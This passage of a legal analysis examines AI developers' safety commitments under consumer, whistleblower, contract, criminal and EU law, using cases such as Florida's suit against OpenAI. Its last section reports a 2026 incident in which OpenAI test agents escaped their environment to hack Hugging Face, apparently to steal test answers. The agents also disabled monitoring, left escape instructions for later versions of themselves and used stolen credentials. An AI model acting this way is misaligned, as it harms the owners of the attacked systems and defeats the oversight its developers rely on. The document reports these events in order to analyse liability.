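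Mealey's reported in *Florida Files Negligence, Strict Liability Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) that the complaint also opens with a screenshot from ChatGPT's website describing the product as "built with safety in mind".

OpenAI's statement about teenagers is Florida's strongest example because it concerns safety, is aimed at parents, and appeared in OpenAI's own marketing. OpenAI can point out that "helps" does not promise complete safety, and that several of the deaths Florida describes happened before the company introduced parental controls in September 2025. A 2026 statement is not false just because an earlier version of the product was dangerous. The references to OpenAI's mission and to building with safety in mind are probably puffery on their own, although Florida can argue that they add to the overall impression.

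Of Florida's claims, the one about testing comes closest to alleging a broken safety commitment, but Florida has not yet supported it well. Florida accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting its testing, but the complaint quotes no statement in which the company told consumers how it tests. The complaint cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework only as evidence of what the company should have done. Florida says the framework required extensive evaluation by highly qualified specialists and outside auditors for high-risk systems, but OpenAI rated GPT-4o as medium risk, so that requirement may not have applied. The pledge of computing power was specific, but Florida would need to explain why a typical ChatGPT user would have cared about it.

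Most of this evidence came from insiders. The account of GPT-4o's testing relies on employees who spoke to reporters, including one who said colleagues "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch." Florida states from its own knowledge what OpenAI said publicly, but it alleges nearly everything about what happened inside the company only "upon information and belief". It will need documents or witnesses to prove those allegations.

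Florida wants a permanent ban on misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them, limits on collecting data from children under 13, and damages. It also seeks up to $10,000 for each willful violation, which includes violations the company should have known about. How a court counts violations could matter more than anything else. The maximum for 50 advertisements would be $500,000 if each advertisement were a violation, but $10 billion if the court counted each of a million Floridians who saw them.

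OpenAI first tried to move Florida's lawsuit to federal court, arguing that the state had raised a federal question by citing the federal law on children's online privacy, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida replied that it was citing that law only to show a violation of state law. In September, Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported that the federal judge had found that the court lacked jurisdiction and had sent the case back to state court.

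In separate suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has raised broader defenses, arguing that it is not liable for a criminal's use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. One victim's widow has also disputed its reliance on the First Amendment, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. These defenses would be stronger against Florida's defective design claims than against its deception claim, because the Florida statute covers services as well as goods and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

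On September 28, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, keep minors off ChatGPT, and stop the company from misrepresenting its safety and accuracy. Uthmeier argues that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

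The motion also uses OpenAI's public calls for limits on AI. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," Florida's lawyers wrote. The argument is clever but not very strong, because a company can sincerely want rules for the whole industry without agreeing that a court should stop only that company. Digital Policy Alert (2026) still listed the motion as under deliberation in mid-November.

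### The Public Citizen suit

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI developers under the Unfair Competition Law. They are asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the nonprofits cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

Such warnings help to show that a practice is unfair, because a company would struggle to deny a danger that its chief executive has described in public. But they make deception harder to prove, because people who have heard the warning know about the risk. Florida faces this difficulty because it accuses OpenAI of hiding ChatGPT's dangers while quoting Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world." It will have to argue that a vague warning about humanity's future does not inform parents about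 what a chatbot might say to their child.

The nonprofits also have to show that they lost money. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organization can qualify if it spent resources responding to a practice that threatened its existing mission. Money spent preparing the lawsuit does not count. An advocacy group that already worked on AI safety could meet this test.

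The remedy is probably the larger obstacle. California courts can decline to issue an injunction that would require them to settle complicated economic policy, and whether to halt frontier AI is an extremely complicated policy question. A narrower order, such as one barring a company from releasing models without the tests it has advertised, would be much easier for a judge to write and enforce.

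If the nonprofits won, many more warnings would become reportable in California, because building a dangerous model could violate a state statute even if the company had never lied about it. Until a court accepts that theory, an employee who relies on it would take a considerable risk.

### Where the employee works

The FTC Act does not prohibit retaliation, so it does not stop a company from firing an employee who sends the agency proof that the company is deceiving consumers. The FTC also has no equivalent of the SEC's whistleblower awards. A bill that Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky announced in October 2026 would protect such employees, but it is not law.

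Other federal laws fill little of this gap. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 protects employees who report violations of federal product safety rules, but those rules mostly cover physical goods. A separate law protects employees only at companies that provide consumer financial services. Sarbanes-Oxley might protect an employee of a listed company who reports the deception as wire fraud, but an honest mistake by the company would not count as wire fraud.

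Everyone else depends on state law, and the differences are large.

| State | Protection for reporting consumer deception | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| California | Section 1102.5 covers violations of any state or federal statute | The report must go to an agency or to the right person inside the company |
| New York | Section 740 covers reasonable beliefs about any violation of law | She usually has to try telling a supervisor before going to a public body |
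| Illinois | The Whistleblower Act covers good-faith beliefs about violations of law | The general protection covers reports to agencies and supervisors, not the press |
| Florida | A statute covers violations of laws that apply to the employer's business | Before going to an agency she must notify the employer in writing, and appeals courts have disagreed on whether a reasonable belief is enough |
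| Washington | Courts allow suits over dismissals that violate public policy | No general statute protects private-sector whistleblowers |
| Tennessee | A statute covers employees who refuse to stay silent about illegal activities | The refusal must be the only reason for the dismissal |
| Texas | Courts protect employees who refuse to commit a crime | Merely reporting a violation does not qualify |

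Connecticut's 2026 AI law includes whistleblower protections for frontier models, and the state enforces the law exclusively through its Unfair Trade Practices Act, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026). A dismissed employee could therefore have to wait for the state to act instead of suing under the AI law herself.

In California, consumer law can help the accountant whose company broke a promise that appears only in a separate voluntary policy. If the company still advertises that it follows the policy, she can report a deceptive claim under section 5 or the Unfair Competition Law. Section 1102.5 protects her if she has reasonable cause to believe that consumers would care about the claim. Her report should say that the company is telling customers something false, which describes a violation of law, rather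 than just that it broke its policy.

An employee's protection for reporting a deceptive safety claim depends much more on the state where she works than on the state where the customers live. Florida can sue over a claim that a team in San Francisco wrote, and California law protects the team members who object to it. A colleague in Austin who worked on the same claim and reported it to the FTC would probably have no protection under Texas law.

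## Safety promises made to governments

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short list of safety commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Breaking the accord does not in itself violate any law, but lying to federal officials about it can be a crime. Stricter rules apply when a developer makes a safety promise in a federal contract or signs the European Union's code of practice for AI models.

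### The White House Accord

The accord calls for four layers of control, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Companies should monitor what their frontier models can do and whether they behave as intended, and make sure the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess them too. An independent board committee should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

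Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. It could hardly be a contract, since the government appears to have promised nothing in return. Basu notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that the text leaves open later "laws or regulations". However, the administration has shown little interest in compulsory rules. Its executive order on AI disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of models, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*.

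The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House announced several. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies also "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

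An employee could easily tell if her company had hired no auditor by New Year's Day. She would find it much harder to show that the company had broken its promise about minimum standards, because the company writes the standards. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, similarly criticizes the whole accord for letting companies define their own oversight. Stan also points out that the auditors' work has no deadline, so a company could hire one in December and receive no findings for years.

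By itself, a missed deadline is therefore only a broken promise, as it was under the 2023 White House commitments. It could violate SB 53 if the company had copied the promise into its frontier AI framework. Five of the six signatories are publicly traded or belong to publicly traded companies, so falsely claiming to have met the deadline could mislead shareholders.

### When a false report is a crime

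Federal law (18 U.S.C. 1001) makes it a crime to "knowingly and willfully" make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. A statement is material if it could influence an official decision, even if the official did not believe it. The speaker need not be under oath. An individual faces up to five years in prison, and a company usually faces a fine of up to $500,000.

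Companies will probably report on the accord to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced in October. The director of national intelligence chairs it, and the FTC chairman is among its leaders (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). One of its working groups deals with the accord, and a defense official is building a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

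A court would probably treat reports to this body as within federal jurisdiction, even though the companies make them voluntarily. In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), the Supreme Court held that "jurisdiction" covers an agency's authorized functions, such as investigating, as well as its power to make binding decisions.

Suppose a compliance officer writes to the task force that an outside auditor "is monitoring" her company's models, when she knows that the auditor has signed a contract but has no access to the models yet. Her statement is false and could affect whether officials press the company further. If she also knew that lying to them was illegal, she has probably committed a crime. She would not have committed one if she had believed a colleague who told her that the auditor had started work, even if she was careless. She would also be fairly safe if she had written only that the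 company "has hired" an auditor, since that is literally true.

A promise can be a false statement if the speaker never meant to keep it. In *United States v. Shah* (1995), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who had promised, when bidding for a government contract, not to disclose his prices to competitors. To use this theory against a signatory of the accord, prosecutors would need evidence of what the signatory intended in September, such as an email from an executive ruling out any outside audit.

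Silence is harder to prosecute. In October, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the task force warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. But a warning does not create a legal duty to report. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), the federal appeals court in Washington overturned an official's convictions for concealing facts from government ethics officers, because no law had required him to disclose them. As under securities law, a company may be safer saying nothing than giving an incomplete account.

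Section 1001 does not protect the employee who reports the lie, but in California section 1102.5 does, because the lie violates a federal statute. 18 U.S.C. 1513(e) also makes it a crime to interfere with a person's job in retaliation for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal crime. Only prosecutors can enforce it, and the word "truthful" may exclude an employee who was reasonably mistaken.

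### Safety promises in federal contracts

A developer takes on much greater liability when it sells to federal agencies. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $28,000 for each false claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth.

Damages depend on the size of the contract. In August 2025, OpenAI agreed to provide ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Triple damages on that price would be too small to deter a company, though the penalties for each claim might be enough. In July 2025, by contrast, the Pentagon announced AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

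A company that breaks a contract commits fraud only if it also makes a false claim, for instance by certifying on an invoice that it ran a test it had skipped. A claim can also be false because of what it leaves out, as the Supreme Court held unanimously in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). The case concerned Yarushka Rivera, a teenager in Massachusetts who died after a bad reaction to a drug prescribed by staff at a mental health clinic. Her parents discovered that many of the staff lacked the qualifications and supervision required by Medicaid, the public health insurance program. The clinic had billed Medicaid for specific services without disclosing this, and the Court held that such bills could be misleading half-truths.

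The Court also called the test for materiality "demanding". Labeling a requirement a condition of payment does not by itself make it material. A court should consider whether the government usually refuses to pay when a supplier breaks the requirement, and whether the violation was minor. If officials paid in full despite knowing about a violation, that is very strong evidence that it was immaterial. A developer that tells an agency about a skipped test therefore has a much stronger defense than one that hides it, even if their models are equally dangerous.

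Ambiguous wording helps a developer less here than it might elsewhere. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a company's liability depends on what it believed when it submitted the claim. A company that thought it was breaking a clause can't escape liability because its lawyers later find a more favorable reading. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, internal messages from before the launch could matter more than the framework's exact wording.

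### Whistleblowers' suits and two settlements

Anyone who knows about a false claim can sue on the government's behalf. The whistleblower files the case in secret, and the Justice Department has at least 60 days, but often takes years, to decide whether to take it over. The whistleblower generally receives 15% to 25% of the recovery if the department takes over and 25% to 30% if she pursues the case alone.

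The closest precedents for AI involve cybersecurity. Defense contractors have to score their own security on a scale from −203 to 110. MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, gave itself 104 in 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its score was −142, but the company did not correct it until June 2023, after the government had sent it a subpoena. In 2025 MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million, of which a whistleblower received $851,000.

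In July 2025 Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it sold federal agencies machines with software weaknesses while falsely claiming that the software met cybersecurity standards. The former director who brought the case received $1.9 million. The government argued that the claims were false whether or not anyone had exploited the weaknesses. An AI developer that skips a promised safety test could face the same argument even if its model never harms anyone.

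Both companies settled, so neither case shows what a court would have considered material. The cybersecurity rules are also far more detailed than anything that now applies to tests for biological or loss-of-control risks, so an AI case would depend more on what the particular contract required.

### A skipped test in a federal contract

Suppose the evaluator's company sells a federal agency access to its models for $2 million a month. The contract requires that, before the agency's staff use a new flagship model, outside experts test its ability to help make biological weapons. In every monthly invoice, the company certifies that it has met the testing requirements. Managers cancel the test, and the company sends six invoices before the evaluator reports the cancellation.

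The invoices are false, and the managers knew the company would keep sending them. To prove materiality, the government could show that the agency had insisted on the clause or had rejected another supplier for refusing it. The company's best defense would be evidence that officials learned of the cancelled test in the second month and kept paying.

The government's loss is difficult to calculate because the agency received a chatbot that worked. If a court decided that an untested model was worth 10% less, the loss would be $1.2 million of the $12 million paid. The company would owe three times that, $3.6 million, plus perhaps $84,000 to $168,000 in penalties. If the court accepted that the agency would not have bought the model at all, it might treat the whole $12 million as lost and award $36 million. With the lower award, the evaluator would receive about $550,000 to $940,000 if the Justice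 Department took over her case.

A contract that required the company to follow its own frontier AI framework would make the framework's fixed duties enforceable in the same way. The contract could also cover a voluntary policy outside SB 53's scope if it named that policy.

Some federal contracts could weaken safety promises. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes a "no-disable clause" that settles who controls a deployed system in the government's favor. Depending on its wording, such a clause could prevent a developer from withdrawing a model even when the developer's own framework requires it.

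### Protection for contractors' employees

Two federal laws protect people who report problems at companies that do business with the government.

| | False Claims Act, 31 U.S.C. 3730(h) | 41 U.S.C. 4712 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees, contractors and agents | Employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients |
| What they can report | False claims, as part of a lawsuit or another effort to stop them | A violation of law related to a federal contract, gross mismanagement or waste, or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" |
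| Recipients | None listed; internal complaints can qualify | Congress, inspectors general, contract officials, law enforcement, and company staff who handle misconduct, among others |
| Link to the punishment | Many courts require proof that it would not have happened without the report | The report contributed to it |
| First step | A lawsuit within three years | A complaint to the agency's inspector general within three years |
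| Main remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay, special damages and legal fees | Reinstatement, back pay, other compensatory damages and legal fees |

Section 3730(h) covers freelance testers, whom SB 53 leaves out, as well as employees. To be protected in the Ninth Circuit, a worker must honestly and reasonably believe that the company may be defrauding the government. The evaluator should therefore mention the invoices, just as an employee who relies on securities law should mention what the company told investors.

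Section 4712 may be more valuable to AI workers. Its clause about danger does not mention a violation of law, and on a natural reading the danger does not have to come from the federal contract. An accountant at a developer that sells to a federal agency might therefore have protection if she reported a dangerous model to a member of Congress, even if her company had broken no promise. A court could reject this reading on the ground that Congress was trying to protect public money and programs. No AI case appears to have tested it.

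The section does not cover work for intelligence agencies. A separate law, 10 U.S.C. 4701, similarly protects employees of Defense Department and NASA contractors.

The private lawsuits face a constitutional challenge. In September 2024 a federal judge in Florida dismissed a whistleblower's case, *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates*. The judge held that a whistleblower who sues for the United States exercises the power of a federal officer and so must be appointed as the Constitution requires. The Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court that covers Florida, heard an appeal in December 2025. Other appeals courts had upheld such suits. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, did so in *United States ex rel. Kelly v. Boeing* (1993), so the evaluator has a better chance there.

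Even if every court adopted the Florida judge's view, the Justice Department could still sue over false claims, and employees could still sue over retaliation because they would be enforcing their own rights. But employees could no longer pursue the fraud themselves when the department declined to, and they might lose their share of any money recovered.

### The European code of practice

In the European Union, a voluntary promise can serve as evidence that a developer is meeting a legal duty. The AI Act imposes duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU, and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. The developer must also assess and reduce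 systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way for companies to show that they meet their legal duties. According to thezvi's *The Week in AI Governance*, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral were among the companies that agreed to sign, while xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused. Meta still has the same legal duties, but it must show the European Commission by other means that it meets them.

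A company can therefore depart from the Code without breaching the Act. Suppose the evaluator's company has signed the safety chapter and sells its new flagship model in Europe. The Code requires independent outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Cancelling the outside test to save time breaks the Code. But the Act does not expressly require outsiders to do the testing, so the company could argue that its internal tests were good enough. If they were not, it has breached the Act.

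The Commission can fine developers that answer its requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so the company would risk a separate fine if it falsely replied that the outside test took place. The Commission has said it will supervise signatories mainly by checking whether they follow the Code, so a company that departs from the Code should expect such requests.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine these developers began on August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for "high-risk"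 AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but it did not propose changing these dates.

### Reporting to the AI Office

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects employees, freelancers, job applicants and former staff who learned about a breach through their work, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. They may report inside the company or go straight to the authorities. If the company then punishes them, it must prove it had other, justified reasons.

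The directive counts conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules as a breach, and it covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to happen. The evaluator's colleague in Dublin could therefore report the cancelled test before the model's release if she reasonably believed that the cancellation left the biological risk inadequately assessed. Her case would be weaker if she knew that an equally good internal test had replaced the cancelled one and reported only that the company had departed from the Code.

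Unlike most of the American laws, the directive sometimes protects people who go to the press. It does so if the authorities have failed to take appropriate action, generally within three months, or if the person reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. An employee who expects a catastrophic release in two days could be protected on the second ground.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. Users can report anonymously, in any official EU language, and attach documents. The tool gives them a secure inbox through which the office can ask questions and send updates without learning who they are. For the tool's first eight months, the directive did not yet protect people who used it to report breaches of the AI Act.

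The directive works through national laws, so the details vary by country, and those that list the covered EU laws one by one may have to add the AI Act. The directive probably does not protect the evaluator in San Francisco, who can use the tool but works under California law. Section 1102.5 covers violations of American statutes and rules, not European ones, and a court might not count a European office as a "government agency". If the cancelled test also breaches SB 53, she would be much safer reporting it to the California attorney general first.

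## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face breach as a test of each law

In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing left its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. SB 53 had been in force for more than six months. But when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach in November, he relied on the state's decades-old general consumer protection statute and public nuisance law.

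### The breach and OpenAI's account of it

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on July 21. The company said its agent had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. A letter to OpenAI from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen colleagues gives more background, drawing on the company's statement and press reports. OpenAI had been testing how well two of its most advanced models, one of them then unreleased, could hack. For the test, it had removed the filters that normally keep its models from "pursuing high-risk cyber activity". The agent was apparently trying to steal the answers to the test.

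The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the breach over about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of its own role only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion.

OpenAI itself disclosed the breach, so there is little dispute that it happened. The dispute is over whether OpenAI ignored warning signs and whether it misled people about its safeguards. No court has ruled on either question.

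### Why the incident-reporting duty did not apply

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they believe there is an imminent threat of death or injury (CalMatters, 2025). At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in that office, said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. His testimony was not a legal ruling, but most of the law's definition supports his view.

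| What counts as a critical safety incident | Did the breach qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury | No. The agent broke into another company's systems, and no injury has come to light |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | Almost certainly not. The harm would have to include more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
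| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but apparently nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The breach was the kind of event SB 53 was meant to address. The law's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions models that evade their developer's control and models that carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. But its rule on loss of control applies only if someone is physically injured. Under that rule, a developer would have to report an escaped model that caused one broken arm, but not one that broke into ten companies and hurt nobody.

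The deception rule provides the best argument that OpenAI had to report, because it doesn't require any injury. OpenAI could answer that escaping through a software flaw is not the same as deceiving the developer, and that it had designed the test to make the models hack. The second answer is weaker because OpenAI wanted the models to attack practice targets, not its own controls, so the test was arguably not "designed to elicit" attacks on those controls. A regulator would still have to show that the escape demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

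A later discovery may fit the deception rule better. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If those agents were doing ordinary work, the exception for tests would not apply. According to SB 53's official summary, which the law firm Sidley reproduces, the bill exempts incident reports from public records requests, so outsiders cannot easily find out whether OpenAI reported this to the state.

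Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, thinks the governor was wrong to choose the narrower law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model's autonomous behavior demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. OpenAI could have disputed that the breach increased that risk, but it could not have avoided reporting just because nobody was hurt.

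### Whether OpenAI broke its own framework

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published framework, and breaking it is a violation even if no one is injured. The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its developer's oversight. If OpenAI's framework promised to isolate or monitor models during tests like this one but OpenAI did not, it violated SB 53, and it would have done so even if the agent had never escaped.

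By July, OpenAI's framework for SB 53 was the Frontier Governance Framework, which promises to evaluate models "before deployment." That promise does little to establish a violation, because OpenAI was evaluating its models when the agent escaped, and a promise to test for dangerous abilities doesn't cover whether the tests are run safely.

The older Preparedness Framework is more useful to OpenAI's critics because it calls for misalignment safeguards during large-scale internal use of some models. But critics would first have to show that SB 53 still covers a document that OpenAI no longer names as its framework. OpenAI could also argue that a test is not large-scale use, or that its narrower reading from the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute applies.

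Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". That may not be a breach of SB 53's framework duty, because an internal security policy that OpenAI never published would not be a frontier AI framework under the law. If the policy he means also appears in the published framework, the same facts could support a claim under SB 53.

### The letter from fifteen states

The letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is dated August 3, less than two weeks after OpenAI announced the breach. The signatories included the attorneys general of Iowa, Florida, Pennsylvania and Texas, but not California's. They had no frontier AI law of their own to cite, and wrote that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes", but named no specific statute.

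The attorneys general also accused OpenAI of having been "on notice of the risks", but they relied on press reports for this claim, some based on anonymous sources. According to these reports, one agent had left instructions for escaping OpenAI's internal constraints, apparently for later versions of itself, monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, and employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the volume of data from simultaneous tests. If the reports are accurate, they help show that OpenAI could have foreseen the breach, but the attorneys general had not yet established that they were accurate.

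The letter asked OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that it could test safely. It also told the company to preserve eleven categories of documents, including any "concerns, complaints, or recommendations" about additional safeguards for testing. A warning an employee sent her manager in June would fall into this category.

The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI protect staff from "any adverse action" for protected whistleblowing or for reporting "any unlawful or harmful activities". Harmful activities include much more than violations of law. But the letter cannot give employees a right they could enforce in court, and the laws of some of the signatories' own states would give them little help. Texas, for example, does not protect an employee who merely reports a violation.

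The demand may still have had some practical value, because a company that expects fifteen states to investigate it has good reason not to fire a likely witness.

### California's investigation and subpoena

California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

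Bonta alleges that OpenAI "continues to stonewall" his investigation. He says the company answered his subpoenas with some publicly available information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders about selected incidents. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

A company may have legitimate reasons to redact documents, such as protecting another victim's security. But if Bonta's account is correct, the office with sole power to enforce SB 53 still could not see most of the evidence four months after the breach. An employee with access to the records could have told the office which documents to ask for.

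The FTC has also reportedly opened an inquiry. The agency usually keeps its investigations confidential, and it does not appear to have announced any findings or brought a case.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI's for-profit company and the foundation that controls it on November 16, in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53, and a summary of the complaint on the forum LessWrong (Vinyas, 2026, *Vinyas's Shortform*) lists no claim under that law. Bonta therefore does not appear to have accused OpenAI of violating SB 53.

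According to Vinyas, the complaint makes these claims:

- OpenAI's business practices were fraudulent, because it made misleading statements about safety and because its agents used impersonation and stolen or falsified credentials to enter other people's systems.
- Its practices were unfair, because it developed highly capable models without safeguards that matched the risk.
- It created a public nuisance, which also makes its practices unlawful under the Unfair Competition Law.

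The claim about misleading statements is the closest to an allegation of a broken safety commitment. The table lists the assurances Bonta attributes to OpenAI next to his allegations in the complaint. None of these allegations is a court finding.

| What OpenAI allegedly assured the public | What Bonta alleges |
|---|---|
| It ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight | In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources |
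| It monitored its models robustly | It learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face |
| Its test environments were secure enough to stop models from breaking out | It told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately omitted or removed protections while training models and experimenting with them |

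If OpenAI explicitly promised "constant oversight" of these tests, Bonta has a strong claim, because investigators can check whether anyone was watching. "Appropriate safeguards" is much vaguer, and OpenAI could call it an opinion. Bonta will also have to show that the public would have understood each statement to cover internal experiments as well as the products OpenAI sells. OpenAI could object to his evidence in the last row on this ground, because removing a filter for an internal test is consistent with a promise about the released model.

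The theory that the agents themselves committed fraud is more unusual. A company is normally responsible for what its employees do at work, but it is unclear whether a court would treat an AI agent's use of a stolen password as a business practice of the company that built it. OpenAI did not ask for the intrusion or know about it at the time. The claims about OpenAI's own statements and safeguards do not depend on how a court would answer that question.

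In California, a public nuisance is broadly something that harms health or interferes with the use of property for a whole community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that the intrusions obstructed their victims' use of their own systems and that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with a device connected to the internet. His best precedent may be *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which a state appeals court upheld nuisance liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was hazardous. But that paint was still on the walls of many houses, while Bonta is relying much more on what future agents might do. OpenAI will presumably argue that it has since fixed the problem.

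The outcome in *ConAgra* also depended on what the companies knew. Bonta similarly alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed its models without adequate safeguards, so an internal warning from before the breach could be important evidence.

#### The relief sought and the missing SB 53 claim

Bonta wants an injunction against the practices he calls unfair and an order to end the nuisance. He also wants OpenAI to repay money and give up profits gained through those practices, and to pay legal fees and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by one company, the maximum penalty would be $200,000. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million Californians who had received a misleading assurance, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

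These remedies may explain why he did not use SB 53, whose only remedy is a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. He would also have had to connect OpenAI's statements to catastrophic risk and address SB 53's good-faith exception. He probably does not have to do either under the Unfair Competition Law.

Bonta could still ask the court to let him add an SB 53 claim if he finds evidence that OpenAI broke its framework. He alleges that the full extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown, so the missing claim does not mean he thinks the company complied with SB 53.

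Other states have also sued: Florida in June over harm to ChatGPT's users, Texas, and eight more on October 14. Vinyas points out that most of those states use the escaped agents mainly to argue that OpenAI deceived its customers. Bonta focuses instead on the owners of the systems the agents attacked and on the wider public. Four days before he sued, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed their own complaint against five developers, which begins with the July breach.

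#### OpenAI's defense

*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to target OpenAI alone for a problem that all the leading AI developers have found. He also said that since July OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a system for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals.

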